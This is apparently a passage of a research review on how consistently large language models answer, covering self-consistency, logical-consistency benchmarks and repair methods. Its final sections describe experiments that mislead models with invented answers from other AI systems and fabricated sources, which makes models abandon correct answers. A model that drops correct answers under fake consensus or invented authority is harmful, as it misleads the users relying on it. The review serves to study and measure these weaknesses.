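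Repeated answers reveal a model's first choice but not its lower-ranked alternatives. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, looked for these alternatives using number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4*x* + 3, but with 15 under another rule on the researchers' list. They asked for the next number in one prompt and the rule in another, both at temperature zero, so their "self-consistency" is agreement between answers to two different questions. The rule fitted the number 67% of the time for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers calculated that choosing among valid answers at random would have produced about 9% and 15%.

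Bartsch and colleagues then examined the token probabilities of text-davinci-003, the only model they tested for which these were available. Valid answers the model had not given nearly always ranked above every invalid one. They conclude that a model can answer consistently while still placing significant weight on other answers. The ranking is good evidence that the model had computed more than one valid answer, but the unchosen ones often had tiny probabilities. Their median log-probability was about −13.8. If the logarithms are natural, that is roughly one in a million, compared with one in a billion for invalid answers. A tester who drew 30 samples would almost never see an answer that unlikely.

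### Errors that never vary

From the start, Farquhar and colleagues excluded consistent errors, such as those caused by a common misconception in the training data. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's 2024 announcement of the work, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Their paper did not measure how common such mistakes are.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original, and inconsistent otherwise. An error can meet this definition even if the model sometimes answers differently. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row.

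Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 series with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four from the Llama 3 series with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ, which covers school science, and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. They therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors were ones that repeated sampling cannot reveal.

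The figures from Pinhanez and colleagues fit this pattern. At a temperature of 0.3, wrong answers that varied fell from 14% of questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 1% with the 70-billion-parameter model, but consistent wrong answers fell only from 22% to 18%. The two models come from different releases, so size is not the only difference. All nine models in the study by Tan and colleagues date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for models from 2026.

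Temperature also affects which errors count as self-consistent. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table was wrong on about 36% of questions at each of the three temperatures, but its consistent errors fell from 22% of questions to 7% as the temperature rose. A tester would therefore find most of its errors stable at 0.3 but unstable at 1.0.

Tan and colleagues next tested how well several detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. They used equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors, so the amount of training data could not explain a difference in scores. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. A probe is a small neural network trained to predict from a model's internal state whether an answer is right.

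| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's failure to detect self-consistent errors follows almost directly from how those errors are defined. If every such error has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can score lower, and the most it can do is tie. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so if 92% of the correct answers also had an entropy of zero, the score would be 0.92/2 = 0.46. Even if all of them did, it would be only 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the observed scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The few above 0.5 probably arose because the detector used 10 samples of its own instead of the 15 that defined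 the error.

The other detectors' decline is more informative because they do not compare samples. Self-consistent errors resembled correct answers in their token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in the model's internal state. The probes lost accuracy but remained well above chance, so the internal state still contained some information about whether an answer was right. However, a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal state, and the probes did worse on self-consistent errors when trained on a different set of questions.

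Tan and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from widespread misconceptions in the training data, or from biases that a model acquires when developers train it on example answers. They leave experiments on the causes to future work.

Long answers may produce stable errors in another way, because a model's early mistakes become part of the text it continues. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with those that immediately followed it. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, of which there were nearly four times as many. Chakrabarti attributes this drop to the model treating its first invention as a settled premise and quickly becoming confident again. The comparison covers only false claims, however. If the entropy of true claims fell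 just as much at the same points in the text, the later false claims would be no harder to catch.

### Asking another model or changing the wording

Since more samples of the same prompt cannot expose an error that never varies, a tester has to change something else.

Tan and colleagues added a second model to help detect self-consistent errors, because they had noticed that different models rarely make the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from a single pair of models, and pairs with more similar training data could share more errors. The researchers gave each question and the first model's answer to the second model, trained a probe on the second model's internal state, and combined its score with the original probe's. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC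 on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, or from 0.73 to 0.83 when the training examples came from TriviaQA.

The improvement is better evidence of whether an answer is true than of whether the model believes it. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's own probe no weight, because the larger model judged school science more accurately. This helps catch mistakes, but another model's knowledge of the right answer is no evidence against the smaller model firmly believing a wrong one.

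The same model can be tested with a reworded question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, report that GPT-3.5 wrongly answered in every sample that 3691 is not prime, sometimes claiming that it was divisible by 7 and 13 and sometimes by 7 and 19. When they asked "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", the model correctly answered yes.

To use this as a detector, Zhang and colleagues had the model write 10 new versions of each question and check that each kept the original meaning. The model then answered each version once at temperature zero. The program compared question-answer pairs, because "no" to "Is it prime?" can mean the same as "yes" to "Does it have other factors?" They call this cross-question consistency, but it is paraphrase consistency as defined here, since every version asks for the same fact.

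| Questions | AUROC from 10 samples of one wording | AUROC from 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Was there a senator from this state who attended this college? | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, which requires combining facts | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions, from web searches | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The nearly perfect scores in the first two rows come from an unusually easy design. Every number in the first set was prime, and every correct answer in the second was "no". The researchers also wrote the wrong answers by reversing the correct ones. The detector would succeed whenever the model answered most of the reworded questions correctly, even if it did so because it tended to say "yes" to one type of question and "no" to the other. The last two rows use varied questions and wrong answers that GPT-3.5 produced, and the gain there was about seven points.

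Zhang and colleagues also point out the opposite failure, in which a model gives a correct answer at temperature zero but several wrong answers at a higher temperature. A detector based on repeated sampling would then flag the correct answer as an error.

A model that has learned a widespread misconception may repeat it however the question is worded, because every version is about the same fact. Detecting the error from the model's answers alone requires a question about something else, such as a consequence of the correct answer that would be false if the misconception were true.

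## Asking logically linked questions: benchmarks and attempted repairs

Researchers ask about the consequences of a model's answers at scale by writing sets of questions whose correct answers depend on each other. They ask a model every question and score each set as a whole.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 sets of five questions. Each set has a base question and four variants whose answers follow from the base question's answer. In one set, every question includes the fact that it is raining and a rule about wet ground.

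| Version | Rule | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

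"If P, then Q" and its contrapositive, "if not Q, then not P", are true in the same circumstances, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. Gu and Chen checked every question by hand, but some of the variants are awkward. A person might answer the double negation with "no", meaning that the ground is not dry, so a failure on that question may be due more to the English wording than to the logic.

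All five questions ask for the same fact, so this kind of set is close to a paraphrase test. Other benchmarks use sets in which several answers together imply another. In a transitive chain, for instance, a model that answers yes to "Are all nurses staff?" and "Do all staff carry badges?" should also answer yes to "Do all nurses carry badges?"

### Turning answers into formulas

For larger sets, a program can check whether the answers are consistent. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan wrote 390 short scenarios about matters such as scheduling and access rights, with groups of about five questions on each. The model labels each statement "entailed" if the premises make it true, "contradicted" if they make it false, and "unknown" if they leave it open. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make all the formulas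 in a list true or proves that none exists, then checks the labels against each other and the premises.

Suppose the only premise is "if the meeting is on Monday, it is in Room 1", or M → R, where M stands for "the meeting is on Monday" and R for "the meeting is in Room 1". If the model labels M "entailed", the program adds M to the list. If the model labels M "contradicted", the program adds "not M", and if the label is "unknown", it adds nothing. The premise doesn't determine whether M or R is true, so the correct label for both is "unknown".

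| Label for M | Label for R | Formulas | Both labels right? | Can all formulas be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | M → R | Yes | Yes |
| Entailed | Entailed | M → R, M, R | No | Yes |
| Entailed | Contradicted | M → R, M, not R | No | No |
| Entailed | Unknown | M → R, M | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model has accepted that the meeting is on Monday but has not concluded that it is in Room 1. The solver finds no contradiction, because "unknown" commits the model to nothing. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would therefore pass every set. Mohammad and Hasan make the same point about negation in *Coherence Under Commitment*, where they argue that a model that accepts neither a statement nor its opposite is consistent but useless. They also measure a model's commitment by adding the probability it gives a statement to the probability it gives the negation.

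A model's score can depend heavily on whether its answers must all be correct or only avoid contradicting each other. Gu and Chen's benchmark contains 50 sets of five questions about "all" and "some". With its reasoning effort set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got all five answers right in only 20% of the sets. All 119 of its wrong answers to the 250 questions were "cannot be determined". If that answer is treated as making no claim, none of the sets contains a contradiction, and the score is 100%.

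The solver makes no logical mistakes, but a language model has to translate the answers into formulas first. Reviewers judged about 93% of a sample of these translations correct. The solver checks the answers together with the premises, so its result also depends on the answers' accuracy. A single answer that conflicts with the premises makes the whole set contradictory, even if the other answers are consistent with one another.

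### How much of the gap accuracy explains

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has produced the largest reported gaps between accuracy and set-level consistency. Its 1,904 questions are grouped into 493 sets, such as a conditional with its contrapositive, or a transitive chain. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.0% of individual answers right but only 46.7% of sets consistent. Across the models, the gap ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

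It is unclear from the paper's abstract whether every answer in a set must be right or the answers must only be free of contradiction. If every answer must be right, independent errors are enough to explain GPT-4.1's score of 46.7%. The sets contain 3.86 questions on average, and 0.83<sup>3.86</sup> is about 0.49, so a model with independent errors would get about 49% of the sets right. With 493 sets, the two-point difference is within sampling error. If the answers must only be free of contradiction, independent errors would produce a higher score, and 46.7% would be evidence that the model has particular difficulty with logical links.

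Independent errors do not explain the largest gaps as easily. If a model's errors were independent and it were equally accurate on every question, the gap under the "all correct" standard could not exceed about 46 points for sets of this size, whatever the model's accuracy. A gap of 57 points must therefore have another cause. Models may find one kind of question in each set much harder than the rest. A model that always got the contrapositive wrong and everything else right would score 75% on sets of four questions but get no set entirely right.

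Gu and Chen's April 2026 results for newer models show this pattern. The table gives each model's accuracy on the base questions and how often its answers to two of the variants matched its answer to the base question. Gu and Chen describe the variant scores as the share of sets in which both answers were right, but some scores exceed the base accuracy, so they more likely record whether the answers matched. The "expected" column is the base accuracy multiplied by the match rates for the four most common variants, roughly the result if errors were independent.

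| Model | Base question right | Contrapositive matches | Double negation matches | All five right, expected | All five right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 57% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 84% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 75% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 83% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 94% | 96.9% |

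All five models did at least as well as the calculation predicts. GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with contrapositives and double negation, together with the five chances to fail in each set, is therefore enough to explain its drop from 98.9% to 60.3%. The base question is also the easiest in the set for this model, so comparing its accuracy on that question with its score on whole sets makes the gap seem harder to explain than it is.

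A model that gets one version of a question right and an equivalent version wrong has still given conflicting answers, whatever the cause. Gu and Chen ran every model except o4-mini at temperature zero. If they repeated the prompts at that setting, GPT-5.4-mini would score close to 100% on self-consistency, even though it fails to give five matching, correct answers in two-fifths of the sets.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's overall score from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's overall score stayed at 86.6% because its score on sets with stacked negations rose from 50% to 94%, while its score on sets about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, the collapse into "cannot be determined" described above. Telling either model to think step by step made almost no difference.

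Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, build the correction for chance into the score, as kappa does. They apply this score to models trained only to continue text. These models did poorly on tests of negation and consistency, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tests.

### Other ways to look for contradictions

*ECF-Bench*, the benchmark in *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models*, has 3,200 groups of questions, and a solver has confirmed the logic of each. A model is given the premises and the conclusion in separate prompts, and it fails if it affirms all the premises but denies the conclusion that follows from them. Seven models failed at rates from 17% to 58%, depending on the logical form and the number of steps.

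This score is less sensitive than "all correct" to the number of questions, but it still depends on accuracy. A model that affirms every premise and independently denies 17% of the true conclusions would break the rule 17% of the time through those mistakes alone. To show that a model fails to connect its answers, a tester must compare the failure rate with the model's accuracy on the same conclusions when it has not affirmed the premises. Conclusions that take several steps are probably harder to judge on their own, which could explain part of the rise in failures with depth.

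A different design needs no answer key. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models on an established procedure for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. The assessor answers 22 detailed questions about the trial, and fixed rules turn the answers into a risk rating for each of five areas. The worst of these ratings generally sets the overall rating. The researchers asked models for both the answers and the ratings, then compared each rating with the one that followed from the model's own answers. A model that misread the trial could still pass if its ratings were consistent with its answers.

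Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave ratings that matched its own answers 87.6% of the time, but the whole chain was consistent in only 45.1% of assessments. Huang and her co-authors call this a catastrophic compounding of errors. The match rates for the five areas were 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99%, which multiply to 47%. If the whole chain requires a match in every area, the 45.1% is again close to what independent failures would produce, and most of the drop comes from the area with the 58% match rate.

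*LogiConBench* tests whether models can recognise consistency when they are given all the statements together. Leading models such as GPT-5 already scored above 95% on older test sets, including BeliefBank, so *LogiConBench* uses a program to generate harder ones. The program starts from simple statements, combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and records which combinations of true and false are possible. It then translates two to five of the resulting formulas into English.

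In the easier task, a model sees the statements, each labeled true or false, and decides whether the labels lead to a contradiction. The best of the 14 models usually reached 85% to 95% accuracy, while some others hardly distinguished consistent sets from contradictory ones. Without examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku called nearly every set of five statements consistent, so it judged 95% of the consistent sets correctly but only 2% of the contradictory ones.

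The hardest task is to list every combination of labels that is free of contradiction. GPT-5 did best, but even with worked examples in the prompt, its list was exactly correct only 34% of the time on average. Most other models got almost none right. With five statements there are 32 combinations, so a model that judged each one correctly 94% of the time would produce a perfect list only 14% of the time, which is close to GPT-5's 15.5%. With two statements there are only four combinations. GPT-5 judged single combinations correctly 93% of the time, which would give about 75% perfect lists, but it got only 41% right, so making a complete list is evidently difficult in itself. The researchers describe models leaving out combinations, repeating them or writing them in the wrong format.

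Each task in *LogiConBench* is a single prompt, so a low score shows that a model is bad at a certain kind of logical puzzle, not that it contradicts itself across separate questions. A model that could list every consistent combination might still tell one user that a swallow has gills and another that it is not a fish, because nothing in either conversation would prompt it to compare the two answers.

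Two users may also reach the same model through different products, with different instructions. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested how this affects consistency by asking four models 120 pairs of related questions under six configurations. The configurations varied the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question) and whether the model had to reason step by step. The models contradicted themselves about twice as often when the two questions in a pair were asked under different configurations as when both were asked under the same one.

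The doubling is evidence that the configuration changes which answers a model gives, but a model could still be coherent under each configuration separately, like the one that picks between two stories about a bridge. The effect was largest for abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of some evidence. This is harder to interpret because two explanations can both be reasonable, and a model told to be cautious may have good reason to choose the duller one. Even when the configuration stayed the same, step-by-step reasoning made contradictions less common on deductive questions but more common on abductive ones. A consistency score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, so figures from studies with different prompts are not directly comparable.

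### Repairs that use a confidence score

Several researchers have tried to remove contradictions after a model has answered, without retraining it. Their experiments also show whether accuracy, self-consistency and set-level consistency can change separately.

The first repairs resolved contradictions by choosing which answer to give up. Kassner and colleagues stored a model's answers in BeliefBank, together with its confidence in each, and used a solver to find the combination of answers with the lowest total penalty. Changing an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds that rule's penalty. Suppose a model answers with a confidence of 0.9 that a swallow is not a fish and with a confidence of 0.6 that it has gills, and the rule "if it has gills, it is a fish" has a penalty of 0.8. The total penalty is 0.8 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for changing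 the answer about fish and 0.6 for changing the answer about gills, so the solver changes the answer about gills. Their second repair put relevant stored answers in front of a new question, as in the example where Macaw changed its answer about the swallow. The answers became both more accurate and more consistent.

BeliefBank relied on handwritten rules. Mitchell and colleagues removed that need with a method called ConCoRD. The main model generates several possible answers to each question, and a second model predicts whether one answer implies or contradicts another, a task known as natural language inference. A solver then picks the combination of answers that best balances the main model's confidence and the second model's predictions. For one model that answers questions about pictures, ConCoRD raised accuracy by five percentage points.

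Neither method can determine which of two conflicting answers is true. Both rely on the model being more confident when it is right, so they would keep a confident misconception and could change correct answers to match it. ConCoRD also compares answers two at a time, so it could miss a contradiction like the one about the train. Showing a model the whole set at once is not a good substitute. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) reports that this missed many contradictions that a search through smaller groups of claims found.

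Consistency-Guided Decoding, the repair in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, also uses natural language inference to find conflicts between answers. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by 6.6 points on average and accuracy by 2.8 points. The largest gain in set-level consistency was 19.7 points, for GPT-4o.

The larger figure may not show a gain in coherence beyond the gain in accuracy, because most of the average gain could come simply from having fewer wrong answers. Under the "all correct" standard, raising accuracy from 83% to 85.8% would by itself raise the share of correct sets from 49% to 55%, a gain of almost seven points. Starting from 70%, the same improvement in accuracy would add about four points. The gain for GPT-4o is much larger than the average, but whether it goes beyond accuracy depends on how much GPT-4o's accuracy improved.

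### Voting compared with a solver

Salla and colleagues provide a better test because they tried both voting and a solver on the same questions. In their repair, the model answers a group of questions in order, and after each answer the solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together with the premises. If they can't, the solver picks out a small group of conflicting answers, and the model receives these and proposes a revision. After two failed attempts, the program drops the model's latest answer and records "unknown".

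The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The solver methods and single answers used a temperature of zero, and the vote used 0.7. Times are relative to the time taken for a single answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Set-level consistency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| One answer, with reasoning written out | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
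| Solver check only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

Voting and repair reached almost the same accuracy, but set-level consistency was 0.63 with voting and 0.94 with repair. The other four models in the comparison showed the same pattern. Higher accuracy alone could explain voting's small gain in set-level consistency. With independent errors and about five questions per group, raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86 would raise the share of entirely correct groups by 14 percentage points, twice the gain in consistency that Salla and colleagues observed.

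The score of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because the repair uses the same test that produces the score. The repair can change any answer that would fail the test to "unknown", which never fails. Most of the improvement came from withdrawing answers in this way. Averaged over the five models, set-level consistency was 0.52 without a solver, 0.84 when the program replaced conflicting answers with "unknown", and 0.91 when the model revised them with the solver's help.

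Salla and colleagues deny that their method works by avoiding commitment, citing a change of only about one point in the share of "unknown" answers. This is hard to reconcile with a second set of results for DeepSeek-R1, in which the solver check raised set-level consistency from 0.62 to 0.92. At least one answer must have changed in each group that went from contradictory to consistent, and these groups were 30% of the total. With about five answers per group, replacing these answers with "unknown" should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by about six points. Both figures could be right if other answers changed from "unknown" to a definite label, but the paper gives no reason for that.

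The two sets of results also differ in DeepSeek-R1's baseline accuracy without a solver, which is 0.80 in one and 0.68 in the other. This difference is larger than any of the methods made. The test questions come from only 39 of the 390 scenarios, and several groups of questions share each scenario, so the groups are not independent evidence. If each scenario counted as one observation, a score of 0.63 would have a standard error of about eight points. The seven points that voting added could easily be due to chance, but the 31-point difference between voting and repair could not.

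### Replacing "unknown" with an answer

A repair can also push a model towards a definite answer. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* that "unknown" can mean either that the premises leave a question open or that the model is unsure about a question they settle. Their method queries the model about both a statement and its negation. It shares part of its name with the ConsistencyBench method but works differently.

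1. If the model calls one true and the other false, the method accepts the pair.
2. If either answer is "unknown", the model looks again and has to name the missing premise if it still cannot decide.
3. If one side now has a definite answer and the other does not, the definite answer settles both.
4. If both sides are still "unknown", the model answers a plain yes or no to whether the premises imply each side. The method uses the result only if exactly one answer is yes.
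5. If the two definite answers conflict, the model chooses between them.

The researchers tried this on 204 problems from FOLIO, a set of human-written logic questions. They used the versions in logical notation so that forming the negation was mechanical. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude initially answered "unknown" to three-quarters of the problems, including most of those that the premises settled. The prompt did not let either model write out its reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models could do.

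The extra commitment made Claude less accurate on the 69 problems that really were open, where the number of definite answers it gave rose from 13 to 21. All 21 are wrong, but a negation test would still count them as consistent because a statement and its negation receive opposite labels. The method also needs between four and five calls per problem on average. The researchers did not compare it with a majority vote over the same number of calls, so asking the original question five times might have helped as much.

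### Reminding the model of its earlier answers

The simplest repair is to show a model what it has already said. On *ECF-Bench*, repeated sampling combined with reminders of the earlier premises cut GPT-4's violation rate from 18.7% to 9.1%. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the questions are no longer independent when the reminders are used. With the premises in the prompt, a low violation rate shows that the model can draw a conclusion from stated premises, which is a different skill from giving compatible answers in separate conversations. Kassner and colleagues' second repair has the same limitation as a test of belief, although it may be just as useful to someone who only wants reliable answers.

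*LogicVault* turns the reminder into a permanent memory. It translates each model answer into logic, stores it, and uses a solver to check each new answer against the whole store. If the solver finds a conflict, LogicVault shows the model the smallest group of conflicting statements, and the model revises its answer. A separate component handles cases where the facts have changed and the old answer should be discarded. Across 500 scenarios and six models, LogicVault reduced contradictions between answers by 78%.

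LogicVault requires no training, so the model's own dispositions don't change. If an operator cleared the stored answers and asked the questions again in separate conversations, the model could contradict itself as often as before. If that 78% is evidence of coherent beliefs, they are beliefs of the model, the stored answers and the solver together.

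## Misleading a model on facts it always answered correctly

If answers to related questions reveal something about a model's beliefs that repeated answers to the same question do not, they should predict behaviour that repeated answers cannot. In January 2026, Xu and colleagues tested this on facts for which a model's self-consistency was perfect. They measured how well the model knew related facts, then tried to mislead it.

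In a pilot, researchers collected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples at a temperature of 0.7. They then asked each question again after showing the model invented answers attributed to several other AI systems, all giving the same plausible but wrong name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, one question asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model had always answered Marcelo Viana, but it changed its answer when the invented answers all named Jacob Palis.

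The pilot does not show whether knowledge of related facts makes a difference, because the researchers did not measure that until the main experiment.

### Scoring a fact by its neighbours

For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues assembled 2,000 facts that do not change over time, 500 each from science, the arts, social science and sport. Each fact has about 7.8 neighbouring facts on average. A language model wrote the neighbours as questions of three kinds:

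- a yes/no question about an attribute of the right answer
- a yes/no question about something that follows from it
- a multiple-choice question that distinguishes it from similar names.

Other models checked the questions, and one of the checks was to answer them without seeing the intended answer. Three human experts then reviewed the questions that remained, and the researchers kept only those that at least two experts approved.

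One of the facts is that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad started in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine. The model named Belfast in every sample, and in the answer the paper prints, it also placed Belfast in Waldo County. But the model answered no when asked "Is Belfast located in Waldo County, Maine?"

Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB) combines the two kinds of result in one score:

NCB = p* × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1/m</sup>

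Here p* is the share of samples in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>m</sub> are the same shares for the m neighbours. Suppose a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right in 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of samples. The product of the four shares is 0.09 and its fourth root is 0.55, so NCB is 0.55. If the model got any one neighbour wrong in every sample, NCB would be zero however well it did on the others.

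This makes the score sensitive to chance, because the researchers drew only 10 samples for each neighbour. If a model always answers seven of eight neighbours correctly, its NCB is 0.75 when it gets the eighth right once in 10 samples and zero when it never does. A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time has an 11% chance of getting it wrong 10 times in a row. A badly worded neighbour can also reduce the score to zero. One of the questions in the paper is "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?", which a model could get wrong because it doesn't connect "Emma" with Queen Emma of Hawaii.

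Xu and colleagues derive the score from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. They assume a model that answers the target correctly is in one of two unobserved states: a structured state, in which it has a coherent grasp of the subject and gets nearly all the neighbours right, or an unstructured state, in which it has memorized an isolated fact and does little better than chance on the neighbours. If the answers to the neighbours are independent within each state, each correct answer multiplies the odds of the structured state by the ratio of the two success rates. With success rates of 95% and 50%, eight correct neighbours multiply the odds by (0.95/0.5)<sup>8</sup>, or about 170.

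The strength of this evidence depends on the lower success rate. A model could have memorized many separate facts about a famous person, and might get 85% of the neighbours right without connecting any of them. Eight correct answers would then multiply the odds by only 2.4. NCB also ignores the amount of evidence. In the original example, four correct neighbours would multiply the odds by 13 and eight would multiply them by 170, but NCB is 1 in both cases because the exponent 1/m cancels out the number of neighbours. NCB is best read as a quiz score on related facts, not as the probability that a model has a structured belief.

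### Pressure from peers and from sources

The researchers misled the models in two settings, peer pressure and source credibility. In each, the added text either stated something false or only drew attention to the wrong answer. The table shows the four versions for a question whose right answer is Newton and wrong answer is Leibniz.

| Setting | False statement | True but misleading text |
|---|---|---|
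| Peers | Other AI systems answer "Leibniz" | Other participants discuss true facts about Leibniz |
| Sources | A text credits Leibniz with facts about Newton | A text presents true facts about Leibniz |

The sources ranged in authority from an anonymous post on a conspiracy forum to a popular technology blog and a biography in the journal *Nature*.

For each model, Xu and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples, ranked them by NCB and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. The next table shows what share of its original accuracy the model lost on each group when it saw one misleading item.

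| Model | Peers, high NCB | Peers, low NCB | Sources, high NCB | Sources, low NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The low-NCB group lost more accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 7.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Each group has between 161 and 250 questions, so the standard error of a difference is about four points, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Repeated sampling could not have predicted the difference, because both groups scored perfectly on it.

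NCB still only weakly predicts whether the model will get any single answer right. Under peer pressure, about 38% of Qwen3-30B's wrong answers in the high- and low-NCB groups were on high-NCB facts. The smallest groups, the top and bottom 5%, have only 27 to 36 questions each, and one comparison between them shows the opposite pattern.

The gap between high-NCB and low-NCB facts widened as more peers gave wrong answers. As the number of wrong peers rose from one to 10, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on high-NCB facts and from 76% to 60% on low-NCB facts. In another test, the researchers kept the number of peers at six and varied how many were wrong. Between none wrong and all six wrong, accuracy fell from 98% to 81% on high-NCB facts and from 97% to 62% on low-NCB facts. A single peer with the right answer noticeably improved accuracy, wherever it appeared in the list.

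Xu and colleagues compare this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which one dissenter greatly reduced the pressure on people to agree with a mistaken group. People also abandon correct judgements under this kind of pressure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that Asch's participants went along with a unanimous group on about 32% of the trials in which the group was wrong.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not reliably help. For Qwen3-30B, it raised the loss on high-NCB facts from 14.6% to 33.9% when the misleading text came from a source, but only from 17.6% to 19.1% when it came from a peer. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn helped in nearly every case, and cut Qwen3-30B's loss on low-NCB facts under peer pressure from 28.8% to 16.0%. However, the model's usual answer was correct on every question in this experiment, so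 a prompt that only returned the model to its usual answer would appear to improve its judgement.

Larger models were not clearly harder to mislead. At every size in the Qwen2.5 series, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, models stayed more accurate on high-NCB facts than on low-NCB facts, and the gap showed no clear trend with size. All these accuracy figures exclude replies in which the model declined to answer. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the version trained to reason at length, declined more often on low-NCB facts, so its true rate of correct answers on them was lower than the figure in the table.

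### Why the pilot's drop was so much larger

Qwen3-30B lost about two-thirds of its correct answers in the pilot, far more than in the main experiment. The pilot used a unanimous group, whereas the table above covers a single misleading item. But group size cannot fully explain the difference, because the model still answered at least 60% of even the low-NCB questions correctly when six or 10 peers all gave the wrong answer.

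The questions and probably the prompts were different too. Judging by the group sizes, about 720 questions passed the 30-sample test in the main experiment, compared with 995 in the pilot. The main peer-pressure prompt also includes an instruction to give its own best answer "based on your training", which may have made the model less likely to follow the others. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference in results. The 33.8% figure is therefore better treated as the effect of one prompt on one model than as a typical loss.

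A drop this large can occur without social pressure. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open models a multiple-choice question, inserted six lines of text and asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", six times, where B is wrong | 66.5% |
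| The same, attributed to numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same, attributed to a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The right answer, six times | 25.7% |

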